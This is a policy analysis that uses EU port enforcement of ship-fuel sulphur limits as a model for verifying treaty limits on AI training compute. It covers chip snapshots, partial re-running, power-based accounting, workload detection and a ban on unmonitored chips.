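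If the documents are in order and the inspector has no other reason for suspicion, the inspection usually ends there. An inspector needs "clear grounds" to go further under IMO's *2019 Guidelines for Port State Control under MARPOL Annex VI Chapter 3* (2019). These include missing or invalid documents, a crew that does not know the procedures, too little compliant fuel for the voyage, and a report from a remote sensor or a portable fuel tester. EU inspectors may also take samples simply to meet their country's quota.

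IMO revoked those guidelines in December 2021, when it adopted new general procedures for port inspections, according to Intercargo's *PSC Inspection on MARPOL Annex VI* (2022), a notice from an association of dry cargo shipowners. IMO last revised these procedures in late 2025. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *TA004 IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026) advises shipowners that inspections still proceed from an initial stage to a more detailed one, but that inspectors should now be much less tolerant of "paper compliance", where a ship's documents are correct but its crew cannot put them into practice.

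EMSA warns that an inspector who spends a long time on the paperwork first may miss a late switch to compliant fuel. A ship at berth in an EU port generally has to burn fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur, even outside an emission control area, and while the main engine is off the crew can switch the remaining machinery over in about two hours. Where there are already grounds for suspicion, EMSA suggests taking a sample without delay.

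A portable tester gives a quick indication, but inspectors do not treat its reading as proof. THETIS-EU has a separate alert for ships whose fuel appeared too high in sulphur on a handheld device when the inspector could not confirm the result in a laboratory. Inspectors can also check the temperature of the fuel line. Crews have to heat residual fuels to about 100–120°C before burning them, but lighter distillate fuels do not need this, so a hot pipe may indicate residual fuel.

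For a laboratory test, the Belgian inspector and the ship's chief engineer agree on a sampling point as close to the main engine as possible. The inspector fills a one-litre bottle, mixes the contents and divides them among three bottles. One stays on the ship in case the owner wants a second opinion. The inspector sends another to an accredited laboratory and stores the third in case the first test shows a violation. EMSA's guidance calls for the inspector to seal and label the bottles in front of the ship's representative, and for both to sign the labels.

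The laboratory rejects any bottle that arrives with a broken seal. Otherwise it mixes the sample again, tests two portions by the X-ray method and averages the results. In an emission control area, an average of up to 0.11% sulphur passes. Belgian inspectors file a police report only if the result is above 0.15%, and that report can lead to a fine. A ship burning fuel with 0.13% sulphur has therefore broken the international rule, but Belgian inspectors will not report it to the police.

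### How many ships inspectors check

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/253* (2015) requires each coastal member state to check the documents of at least 10% of the individual ships that call there in a year, and to test the fuel on a minimum share of those ships.

| Member state's coast | Share of checked ships whose fuel it must test | Equivalent share of all ships calling | Lowest share after reductions |
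|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely on an emission control area | 40% | 4% | 2% |
| Partly on one | 30% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Not on one | 30% (20% before 2020) | 3% | 1.5% |

A country can reduce its sampling quota by up to half if it uses remote sensing or quick scans to identify possible violators, or if it checks the documents of at least 40% of the ships that call at its ports. It may also test a ship's sealed delivery sample instead of drawing fuel from the pipes. If inspectors catch a supplier at least three times in a year delivering fuel that does not match the delivery note, countries must also sample that supplier's fuel during deliveries.

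About 5,500 ships call at Belgian ports each year, so the annual quota is 550 document checks and 220 samples, or 110 samples with the full reduction. Between 2016 and 2022, Belgian inspectors carried out 12,148 inspections, or 1,735 a year, more than three times the minimum. They took 871 samples, or about 124 a year, which is close to the reduced minimum and equals one sample for every 44 ships that called. A shipowner with papers in order who had attracted no suspicion faced a small chance of a fuel test in any one year.

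### What documents and samples revealed

Between 2015 and 2022, European inspectors checked ships' documents more than 110,000 times under these rules and took more than 26,000 fuel samples. About 4% of the samples failed, both in the countries around the North Sea and Baltic and in the rest of the EU. Port sampling meets the first two conditions for a tested method because it has been done on this scale and by officials independent of the shipowners.

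It is less certain how much of the compliance is due to sampling. The share of samples that failed rose in 2016 and 2017, fell steeply until 2020 and then levelled off, apart from a slight rise around the North Sea in 2022. In the early years, inspectors were still gaining experience and getting better information about which ships to board, so part of the early rise probably reflects better targeting rather than worse behaviour. The later fall coincided with the global limit and cheap fuel, and the 2022 rise coincided with a jump in fuel prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

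In the Belgian figures, the apparent rate of compliance depends on the method of checking. Van Roy and colleagues report that 99.5% of ships had fuel with less than 0.15% sulphur according to the document inspections, but only 92.2% did according to the fuel samples.

Both figures are biased. The 99.5% is too high because an inspector who finds nothing suspicious in the documents will usually leave without a sample, so a ship with convincing papers and illegal fuel counts as compliant. The compliance rate among sampled ships is biased downward because inspectors concentrate on ships with odd paperwork, earlier violations or an alert from an aircraft. Samples taken after an aircraft alert averaged 0.21% sulphur, against 0.087% for the others. Leaving out the samples that followed alerts raises the compliance rate from 92.2% to 94.1%, but the remaining ships are still not a random sample.

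Half a per cent of 12,148 inspections is about 61 ships, and 7.8% of 871 samples is about 68. The two rates may therefore largely describe the same violators, divided by all inspections in one case and by the samples in the other. If so, the high figure for documents means only that inspectors found no violation on the other 12,000 or so ships, not that they confirmed those ships complied.

These counts also put rough bounds on the violation rate among inspected ships. The rate was about 0.6% if every unsampled ship complied, and about 6% if unsampled ships broke the limit as often as those sampled without an aircraft alert. Of the ships that Belgian aircraft measured at sea, 94.2% were below 0.15% sulphur. This suggests a rate near the upper bound, but ships have more reason to comply in port, where inspectors can board them.

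Across the North Sea and Baltic countries as a whole, unlike in Belgium, document inspections found problems more often than fuel samples did. Around the North Sea, inspections found problems on 7% of ships, and 5% of samples failed. Around the Baltic, the figures were 3% and 2%. This is probably because these document figures include faults in the paperwork itself, such as missing delivery notes and unrecorded fuel switches, whereas the Belgian 99.5% refers only to sulphur content. Such faults are violations, but they are weak evidence that a ship used fuel over the sulphur limit. In the rest of the EU, as in Belgium, samples revealed problems more often, with 4% failing, while document inspections found problems on 2% of ships.

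Inspectors could remove much of this uncertainty by choosing some ships at random. *Article 13 Sampling and analysis* of the EU's Sulphur Directive requires samples to be representative of the fuel that ships are using, but the Commission's decision allows countries to fill their entire quota with suspicious ships. That makes sense for catching violators, but it means the results can't be used to estimate the whole fleet's compliance rate. If 4% of a random sample of 1,000 ships failed, inspectors could estimate the fleet's failure rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, with a small fraction of the effort European inspectors already make.

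A treaty on training compute would need the same precaution. If auditors compared developers' reports only with the developers' own records, they could arrive at a figure like Belgium's 99.5%, and governments could not tell whether developers had kept to the limit or only recorded that they had.

### Gaps in the data

Researchers know much less about inspections outside Europe. Authorities elsewhere publicise individual cases, such as the ship caught at Qingdao, but these don't show how many ships passed. Singapore, China and the United States do not appear to publish a series giving the numbers of ships inspected for sulphur, samples taken and samples that failed. This is a serious gap for a worldwide limit, especially as Singapore sells more ship fuel than any other port. The evidence that port sampling works comes mainly from rich European countries with short distances between ports,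 a shared database and a legal duty to inspect.

Even the European data are incomplete. EMSA's public website shows the number of document inspections and the number of violations found by sampling, but not how many samples inspectors took. Researchers had to ask the agency for that number to calculate a failure rate.

Port inspections also depend on people being able to board ships, which the pandemic made harder in 2020, the first year of the global limit. Van Roy and colleagues cite a 27% fall in inspections during the pandemic under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, through which European countries and Canada coordinate port state control. Belgium kept up its planned number of sulphur inspections and samples, even though port calls fell 8% from 2019 to 2020, and the EU as a whole recorded only a small drop in sulphur checks. There appear to be no public figures on how far countries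 outside Europe suspended their sulphur checks.

### Why fuel is easy to sample

Inspectors can test a ship's fuel in port without having watched the voyage, because some of the fuel is normally still in the tanks and pipes. If the crew has burned a whole batch, the sealed delivery sample is still kept for at least a year and the delivery note for three. A chip, by contrast, keeps no trace of last month's calculations, so an inspector who arrives afterwards has nothing to test unless someone recorded them at the time.

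The physical properties of fuel also make cheating harder. A one-litre sample can represent a whole tank if the fuel is well mixed, and the crew cannot destroy the sulphur or hide it from an X-ray test. Diluting the sulphur takes large amounts of cleaner, more expensive fuel, which cancels the savings from cheating.

The fuel supplier provides a check that does not depend on the shipowner's honesty. The supplier wants to avoid blame for bad fuel, the shipowner wants to avoid paying for it, and representatives of both sign the sealed sample. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company has a similar counterpart, which keeps its own billing records, but a developer that owns its chips has none.

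Sampling also takes little time. Van Roy and colleagues estimate that 110 samples take 275 working hours, or two and a half hours each, not counting travel or laboratory work. Eight inspectors can therefore cover a country with some of Europe's busiest ports. Because sampling is quick, it is also practical to keep duplicates. The ship has one bottle and the authorities have two, all from the same litre of fuel, so an owner who distrusts the official laboratory can send the ship's bottle to another. A similar arrangement would help rival governments verify a treaty, since neither side would have to take the other's measurements on trust.

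A ship can hand over a fuel sample freely because a competitor who obtained it would learn little of commercial value. The supplier has already written the sulphur content on the delivery note. The records that would best prove how a developer trained a model include its code, its data and the model itself. These are among the most valuable things the developer owns, so it could not leave copies with an outside laboratory as freely.

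## Checking a declared training run

Neither a chip nor a finished model keeps a reliable record of past training, so a data centre has no equivalent of a ship's leftover fuel unless someone creates it during training. Most proposals would create a record that the developer cannot change later and have the verifier compare the developer's account with it.

### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips themselves take the samples. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a cluster holds a share of the model's parameters, or weights. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy that chip's share of the weights to storage and calculate a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash,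 and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

The hash serves the same purpose as the seal on a fuel sample. It is stored where only the chip's built-in software can write, while the developer keeps the snapshot itself, much as a ship keeps its sealed delivery bottle. The snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could prepare for them.

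Inspectors would later pick chips at random from a list of all the chips the developer owns. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but most ways of doing so damage the chip, and an inspector would probably notice the damage. A developer unwilling to let inspectors into its data centre could send the selected servers to a neutral site.

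A snapshot of part of a model's weights means little by itself, so the developer has to supply a training transcript to explain where it came from. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model saved at intervals, known as checkpoints. If the transcript is true, repeating the training it describes should produce weights that match the snapshot. The verifier can then work out from the transcript how many operations the run took.

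Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit adapted a shortcut called proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues had published in 2021. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the listed data and sees how close the result comes to the later one. If W is the developer's later checkpoint and W′ is the verifier's version, the segment passes when

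‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because small hardware differences make even two honest repetitions produce different weights.

Forged transcripts are the main weakness. Other researchers soon showed that some forgeries could pass the original proof-of-learning test, and a state might willingly use more compute on a forgery than on the training it was hiding. Shavit set a stricter standard, under which producing a convincing forgery must take an impractical amount of resources, but left finding a method that meets it to future work. A treaty could make forgery harder by requiring developers to register their settings and data before training, and to start each run from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors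 do, so that developers have to commit to a transcript without knowing how verifiers will examine it.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of a developer's chips took part in a prohibited run, and inspectors check n chips at random. Each check misses the run with probability 1 − f, so all n miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one of the chips is therefore

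P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1% and n is 300, (1 − f)^n is about 0.05 and P is about 95%. The formula does not include the total number of chips, so inspectors need about 300 checks whether the 1% is 100 chips out of 10,000 or 10,000 out of a million.

The formula assumes that the inspectors' list includes every chip, that the developer cannot influence the draw or alter the records afterwards, that every chip in the run holds evidence, and that the inspectors always recognise it. A few missing snapshots would do little harm. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of them will have saved none after 30 days, which lowers P from 95% to 94%. An incomplete list is much more serious, because inspectors cannot draw a chip that is not on it.

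Random checks work better for finding a large training run than for finding a ship with illegal fuel. A run uses many chips, and checking any one of them can reveal it, whereas inspectors have to catch each ship separately. An average ship that calls at Belgian ports has roughly a one in 44 chance of a fuel test each year. Checking the same share of a developer's 10,000 chips would mean 227 checks, which would have about a 90% chance of finding a run that used 1% of the chips.

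A run of a given size is harder to catch when the total stock of chips is larger, because it uses a smaller share of them. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within about a month of its end. The figures assume H100s working at full speed and one snapshot every ten days.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
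|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

At the 10^24 ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 7,600 checks a year for a stock of 100,000 chips.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to look for runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors. Belgium's eight fuel inspectors each carry out about 217 inspections a year, most of which cover only documents. But they have to travel between ships, whereas the chips in a data centre are side by side.

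The scheme is also poor at catching runs that only just exceed the limit. A snapshot from before the run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there, and a run that ends soon afterwards leaves few later snapshots to find. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, whereas a fuel laboratory can tell 0.54% sulphur from 0.50%. Inspectors could compensate by searching for runs half the size, but that would take about twice as many checks.

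### Other ways to record what chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and three co-authors, describes a wider range of options. Each of its six kinds of check could in principle verify an agreement alone. Three depend on people rather than equipment, and the table combines these in its last row.

| Check | What it records | What the verifier compares with the declaration | What is still missing |
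|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed certificates of the code and data behind each result | Whether the certificates match the declared work and leave nothing out | Chips that can withstand attack by a state; a reliable way to locate model weights and data |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips, servers or racks | Whether the declared work would produce that traffic | Suitable taps; software to analyse the traffic; access to the fastest links |
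| Sensors and partial re-running | Power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions | Whether repeated segments match, and whether the declared work explains the readings | Suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures; secure clusters for re-running; tests for forged code and data |
| Personnel | What staff tell whistleblower programmes, interviewers or intelligence agencies | Whether their accounts agree with the declaration | Protected channels for staff; evidence of how often they would reveal a violation |

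Security features in the chips would give the most detailed view of a training run. They depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with system software that an agreed authority has approved. That software would then sign a certificate for each piece of work, and a limited open-source version of such certificates already exists. But the developer has physical control of the chips, and hardware security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

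Separate devices avoid part of this problem because both sides can examine them and engineers can add them to existing data centres. But it is difficult to reach the most important traffic with network taps. The fastest links between chips use proprietary hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips, and a tap placed further out captures less of this traffic.

A related idea is to put a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this "guarantee processor", which would count operations, guard against counting any twice, and destroy its secret keys if anyone broke in. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. They expected most of the methods they reviewed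 to need years of development, but thought physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology.

Checks that rely on staff could begin soonest. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 on Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people who build and run the data centres. A verifier could show some of these people what their employer had declared and ask, within agreed limits, whether it was true. Staff might also reveal an attempt to tamper with the technical checks. But there is no formula for the chance that someone will speak up. A state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, which can be smaller as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

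### Repeating part of a training run

Two research projects tested partial re-running on real training runs in autumn 2026. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into short segments and publishes a hash that covers all the checkpoints from each pass through the data. A random draw then selects the segments the verifier will repeat, using numbers generated after the hash was published. The trainer can delete the checkpoints for the other segments, which saves storage because a single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

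Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines quick tests of how a model behaves with occasional re-running. They tried the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and found that it added little to the trainer's costs. Both projects aim to help researchers show that they obtained their results honestly. A government set on cheating could put far more money and skill into a forgery than a researcher could.

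The sampling formula applies to segments as well as chips. If a developer has forged 1% of the segments, checking 300 at random will find at least one forgery about 95% of the time, provided the test recognises forgeries. If the run has 100,000 segments, the verifier has to repeat only 0.3% of it.

Checking a training run by repeating part of it costs far more than testing a fuel sample. Repeating 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run takes 10^23 FLOP, or 29 days on 100 H100s at 40% utilisation. This adds little to the cost of the original run, but it requires a computing facility, whereas a fuel inspector needs a bottle and an ordinary laboratory.

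Repeatability is a greater weakness. The tolerance ε has no experimental basis comparable to the reproducibility figure for fuel tests. If it is too small, honest developers will fail the check, and if it is too large, it leaves room for forgery. A standards body could provide that basis as is done for fuel, by having several laboratories repeat the same training segments on different equipment and publishing how much the results differ. None appears to have done so yet.

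### Accounting for all the compute

Re-running the declared training can show that a developer did that work, but not that it did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, a verifier can use compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the total the chips could have done. Fuel inspectors do something similar when they check whether a ship's delivery notes and tank levels account for the fuel it has burned.

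For example, a cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the developer declares 4.5 million chip-hours of inference, 2 million of permitted training and 300,000 of idle time, and the verifier is satisfied that these figures are correct. The remaining 400,000 chip-hours could supply about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is too little for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Two such months would leave enough, so the verifier has to keep a running total of unaccounted chip-hours.

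A power meter could check the developer's claims about idle time and slow work. Declared work should use a predictable amount of electricity, and anything above that may be undeclared computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well this works on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They divide the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out by the amount of work the chip could have done in the same period. From the power reading alone, this ratio is 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed one because they measure the chip's capacity in the number format that the operator declares, and hidden work could run in a faster format.

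This worst case is an upper bound that an operator might not be able to reach, but the paper also presents a schedule that hides at least 0.41. Under the tightest restrictions the paper considers, which include re-running the declared work under known operating conditions, the bound falls to 0.059.

A share of 0.059 is still a lot of compute in a large cluster. If the same share applied to H100s, a verifier watching 10,000 of them could not rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP after about 20 days, or one of 10^25 FLOP after about 200. Power-based accounting would therefore be much more useful for a high limit than for the low ceiling in the draft treaty. A ship's fuel use is easier to check because a given engine at a given speed burns a fairly predictable amount, while the energy a chip needs for one operation varies with the kind of arithmetic and even with the numbers involved.

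### Telling training from inference

A limit on training also requires the verifier to distinguish training from other work the same chips can do, such as inference or weather forecasting. In 2023, Shavit knew of no straightforward way to do this and expected that governments would have to leave some chips unmonitored until someone found one.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, then trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief step, absent from inference, in which the chip updates the model's weights.

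They then made 680 more recordings of training disguised in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised the result for the fourth to at least 98%. Earlier in the year, Rahman and Tajdari got about 98% accuracy using the chips' own sensors, but only 43% against the hardest disguise. An operator who controls the software can also falsify those sensor readings.

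A classifier of this kind may fail against a disguise that nobody anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead trains a detector only on the declared work and has it flag everything else. On one H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

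The false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. That half hour produced no false alarms, but it was too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,000 an hour in a cluster of 10,000 chips, so a verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

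The detector also depends on an accurate recording of the operator's declared work, whereas a fuel laboratory can calibrate its instrument without the shipowner's help. When Kimpson used a recording from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If an operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers supervise the recording, spread it over several sessions, and test the detector from time to time with work they know to be training.

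A meter on a data centre's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Other equipment that works in a similar cycle can set it off, and nobody has yet tested it on a real data centre.

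Disguising training also slows it, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments. The disguise that worked best against the data-centre meter required 93% to 267% more compute to train a small model equally well. Shipowners face a similar obstacle, because diluting sulphur takes expensive clean fuel. However, a government that badly wanted a prohibited model might accept the delay and the extra compute.

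Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that would make classification less important. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could check the equipment and its connections without seeing the developer's code.

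### Protecting developers' secrets

Developers have good reason to object to handing over training transcripts, because a rival could use them to copy years of work. Sensors raise the same concern in a milder form. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have recovered a model's structure and weights from physical signals like those measured in their study. A verifier's device could also hide equipment for spying or sabotage.

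The usual answer is to let the verifier run its tests without seeing the material. In Shavit's version, the developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript. It later loads the real files into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that has no outside connection and that both sides have agreed to rely on. Software on the cluster checks that the files match the hashes, reruns the selected training segments and reports whether they passed. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, neither side would have to trust the other's guards. The verifier would supply and guard the chips, and the developer would guard the exits and make sure that little information beyond the verdict leaves the building.

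Confidential computing offers similar protection through the chip's design. Each side encrypts its data so that only a program both have approved can use it, and the chip signs the result to show that this program produced it. Nvidia and other manufacturers already sell chips with this feature. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, but the pilot covered safety evaluations of a model, not the compute behind a training run. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technology, so a developer with state-backed rivals might hesitate to rely on it.

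Network taps can also work without revealing the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passed. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later ask the developer to produce the data behind a random selection and examine it in a secure facility. By the sampling formula, if 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The device would not stop secret training inside the building, but it should make getting the resulting model out unnoticed very hard. It exists only as a specification, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

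Trusted clusters do not exist yet either, and the choice of chips for them would be contentious. To repeat a segment closely, a verifier would want the same kind of chip the developer used. If China were checking an American developer, that would probably be an American chip, which Chinese inspectors might suspect of containing a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware, but the verifier's results would then differ more from the developer's, so the tolerance would have to be wider.

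## Banning possession of fuel and of unmonitored chips

Ships burn most of their fuel out of sight of inspectors. Until March 2020 the sulphur limit applied only to fuel that a ship used, so a port inspector who found a tank of fuel with 3.50% sulphur still had to show that the crew had burned some of it. If the crew had switched to compliant fuel the day before arriving, a sample from the fuel line would pass, and the inspector would have to prove the violation from the ship's own records.

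The carriage ban made it an offence to possess non-compliant fuel. Some proposals for limiting training compute would similarly forbid anyone to keep more than a few AI chips outside sites that a verifier monitors, because an inspector can count chips but cannot see what they computed in the past.

### What the carriage ban prohibits

IMO's environment committee adopted the ban in October 2018, and it took effect two months after the 0.50% limit. The ban extended the limit to fuel that a ship carries for its own use. Cargo is exempt because, as IMO explains, Annex VI defines fuel oil as fuel delivered to a ship for its propulsion or operation. On the day the ban took effect, IMO stressed in a statement, which appears in Fuels & Lubes' *IMO 2020 sulphur limit implementation*, that the limit had not changed and that the ban was an extra means of enforcing it, particularly in port.

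Shipowners had lobbied for the ban. ICS wanted to stop dishonest operators from undercutting honest ones, and it was worried about a gap in the treaty. A ship registered in a country outside Annex VI could in theory have escaped the limit on a voyage to another such country. Under the ban, inspectors can check that ship's tanks as soon as it calls at a port in any country that has joined the annex.

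The ban still leaves some violations hard to prove. A crew can burn the last of its illegal fuel before reaching port, leaving the inspector with only the delivery notes and the ship's fuel consumption as evidence. The ban also covers only fuel above 0.50% sulphur, although the limit in emission control areas is 0.10%. A ship in the North Sea may lawfully carry 0.50% fuel for use in the open ocean, so an inspector must still show that the crew burned it inside the control area.

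### Ships that could not buy compliant fuel

A ship that cannot find compliant fuel files a fuel oil non-availability report (FONAR), but the report does not exempt it from the limit. The port state examines the evidence and decides what to do. It may inspect a ship more thoroughly if the owner's claims are weak or frequent. IMO expects owners to plan ahead to get compliant fuel, even if that means moving the ship to another berth.

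The carriage ban made it illegal for these ships to carry any high-sulphur fuel left in their tanks. According to IBIA's *Some unresolved issues remaining around IMO 2020 non-availability situations*, many governments wanted ships to pump it off at the first port of call, which is not always possible. IMO later left the decision to the port state, in cooperation with the flag state and the ship. DNV, a company that certifies ships, warns in *Fuel oil non-availability report (FONAR)* that in the worst case a ship has to unload the fuel and clean its tanks, which can cost more than the cheap fuel saved.

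Shipowners filed 41 reports in January 2020, six in February and one in early March, according to Middle East Metals' *IMO compliant fuel more available in ports*. Of these 48 reports, 39 concerned ports that lacked one or more compliant fuels. The other nine came from ships whose fuel failed a test after they bought it. IMO counted 55 cases in all of 2020, in a world fleet of more than 60,000 ships. An IMO official told a conference covered by S&P Global that the total had reached only 59 by late March 2021.

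About 47 of the 55 reports in 2020 therefore came before the carriage ban took effect. The steepest fall, from 41 to six, happened in February, so the ban can't have caused it directly. Shipowners may have anticipated the ban, since a ship that took on high-sulphur fuel in February risked still having it in March. But suppliers also had another month to stock compliant fuel, and the pandemic soon reduced demand. That spring, the shipping lawyer Beth Bradley told Ship Technology that reports had slowed after the ban but that some places, such as Cuba, were still short of compliant fuel.

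The small number of reports is good evidence that ships could buy compliant fuel almost everywhere, but weak evidence of compliance, because a crew that burns high-sulphur fuel to save money has no reason to report it. Few inspectors were checking tanks in the ban's first months. The United Kingdom suspended routine port inspections, including sulphur checks, on 1 April 2020, and Bradley's impression was that no country was testing as much as it would have without the pandemic.

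### Ships with scrubbers

A ship with a scrubber must keep its exhaust as clean as if it were burning compliant fuel. Its instruments continuously measure sulphur dioxide (SO₂) in the exhaust, in parts per million, and carbon dioxide (CO₂), in per cent. The equivalent sulphur content of the fuel, in per cent, is

S = 0.0232 × SO₂ / CO₂

In an emission control area the ratio of SO₂ to CO₂ must stay below 4.3, which corresponds to 0.10% sulphur.

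The Belgian aircraft programme checks these ships without relying on their own instruments. Between 2020 and 2022, Van Roy and colleagues measured 2,363 ships by flying through their exhaust. Of these, 496 (about 21%) had scrubbers. The table shows how many ships had readings high enough to trigger an alert after an allowance for measurement error.

| Equivalent sulphur content | Ships with scrubbers | Ships without |
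|---|---|---|
| 0.13% to 0.20% | 16 | 22 |
| 0.20% to 0.30% | 12 | 6 |
| Above 0.30% | 16 | 5 |
| All alerts | 44 | 33 |
| Share of ships measured | 9% | 1.8% |

Van Roy and colleagues report a violation rate of 15% for ships with scrubbers, but 44 out of about 496 is 9%. They also report that these ships made up 59% of the suspected violators, although their counts give 57%. Even with these corrections, ships with scrubbers set off alerts about five times as often as other ships, and nearly ten times as often for readings above 0.20%.

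All 12 readings above 0.50% came from scrubber ships. If a scrubber fails while the ship is burning fuel with 3.50% sulphur, the ship emits 35 times as much sulphur dioxide per tonne of fuel as the 0.10% limit allows. A ship that has no scrubber and switches fuels too late is probably burning 0.50% fuel, which is five times the limit. Some scrubber ships exceed the limit because their monitoring instruments are faulty, and others because the crew ignored an alarm or deliberately ran the scrubber less to save energy.

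The same readings offer some indirect evidence that the carriage ban works on ships without scrubbers. A ship that switches fuels late is still burning whatever it carried across the ocean. If many of the 33 suspected violators without scrubbers had been carrying 3.50% fuel, some of their readings should have been far above 0.50%, but none were. However, the sample is small, and a crew with illegal fuel on board has more reason than other crews to switch on time.

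Port inspectors have had little success catching scrubber ships that break the limit. The ships must keep 18 months of data on their exhaust and discharge water, including the water's acidity and pollutants. Van Roy and colleagues found that checking these logs takes a long time and seldom reveals a fault. After some alerts, the logs showed lawful values or only a brief excess, and in one confirmed case the owner escaped a penalty by proving due diligence.

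Researchers had trouble with the logs even when shipowners cooperated. Van Roy and colleagues asked seven companies for data to compare with the aircraft's measurements, and four agreed. For some of their ships, the times and positions in the log did not match the ship's tracking signal, so they often had to correct the logged times before using the data.

Belgian inspectors examined 974 scrubber ships between 2016 and 2022 and confirmed three violations. They found two of these in the six inspections that followed an alert from the aircraft, and only one in the other 968. If scrubber ships had violated the limit in port as often as they set off alerts at sea, inspectors would have found about 87 violations. Across Belgian and other EU ports, inspectors confirmed 41% of the alerts about scrubber ships that they followed up. Even if only that share of alerts was genuine, they would have found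 about 35. Better behaviour in port may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably reflects how little an inspector can learn from the logs.

### A limit on unmonitored chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university laboratory with three such servers would have to move them to a monitored site or have them monitored in place.

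The limit of 16 chips leaves a wide margin below the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need almost five years to reach the ceiling, or about half that if they trained in 8-bit precision. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the treaty requires approval and monitoring, in only 18 days. The possession rule would help to enforce the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP but would do little to reveal unapproved runs between the two thresholds.

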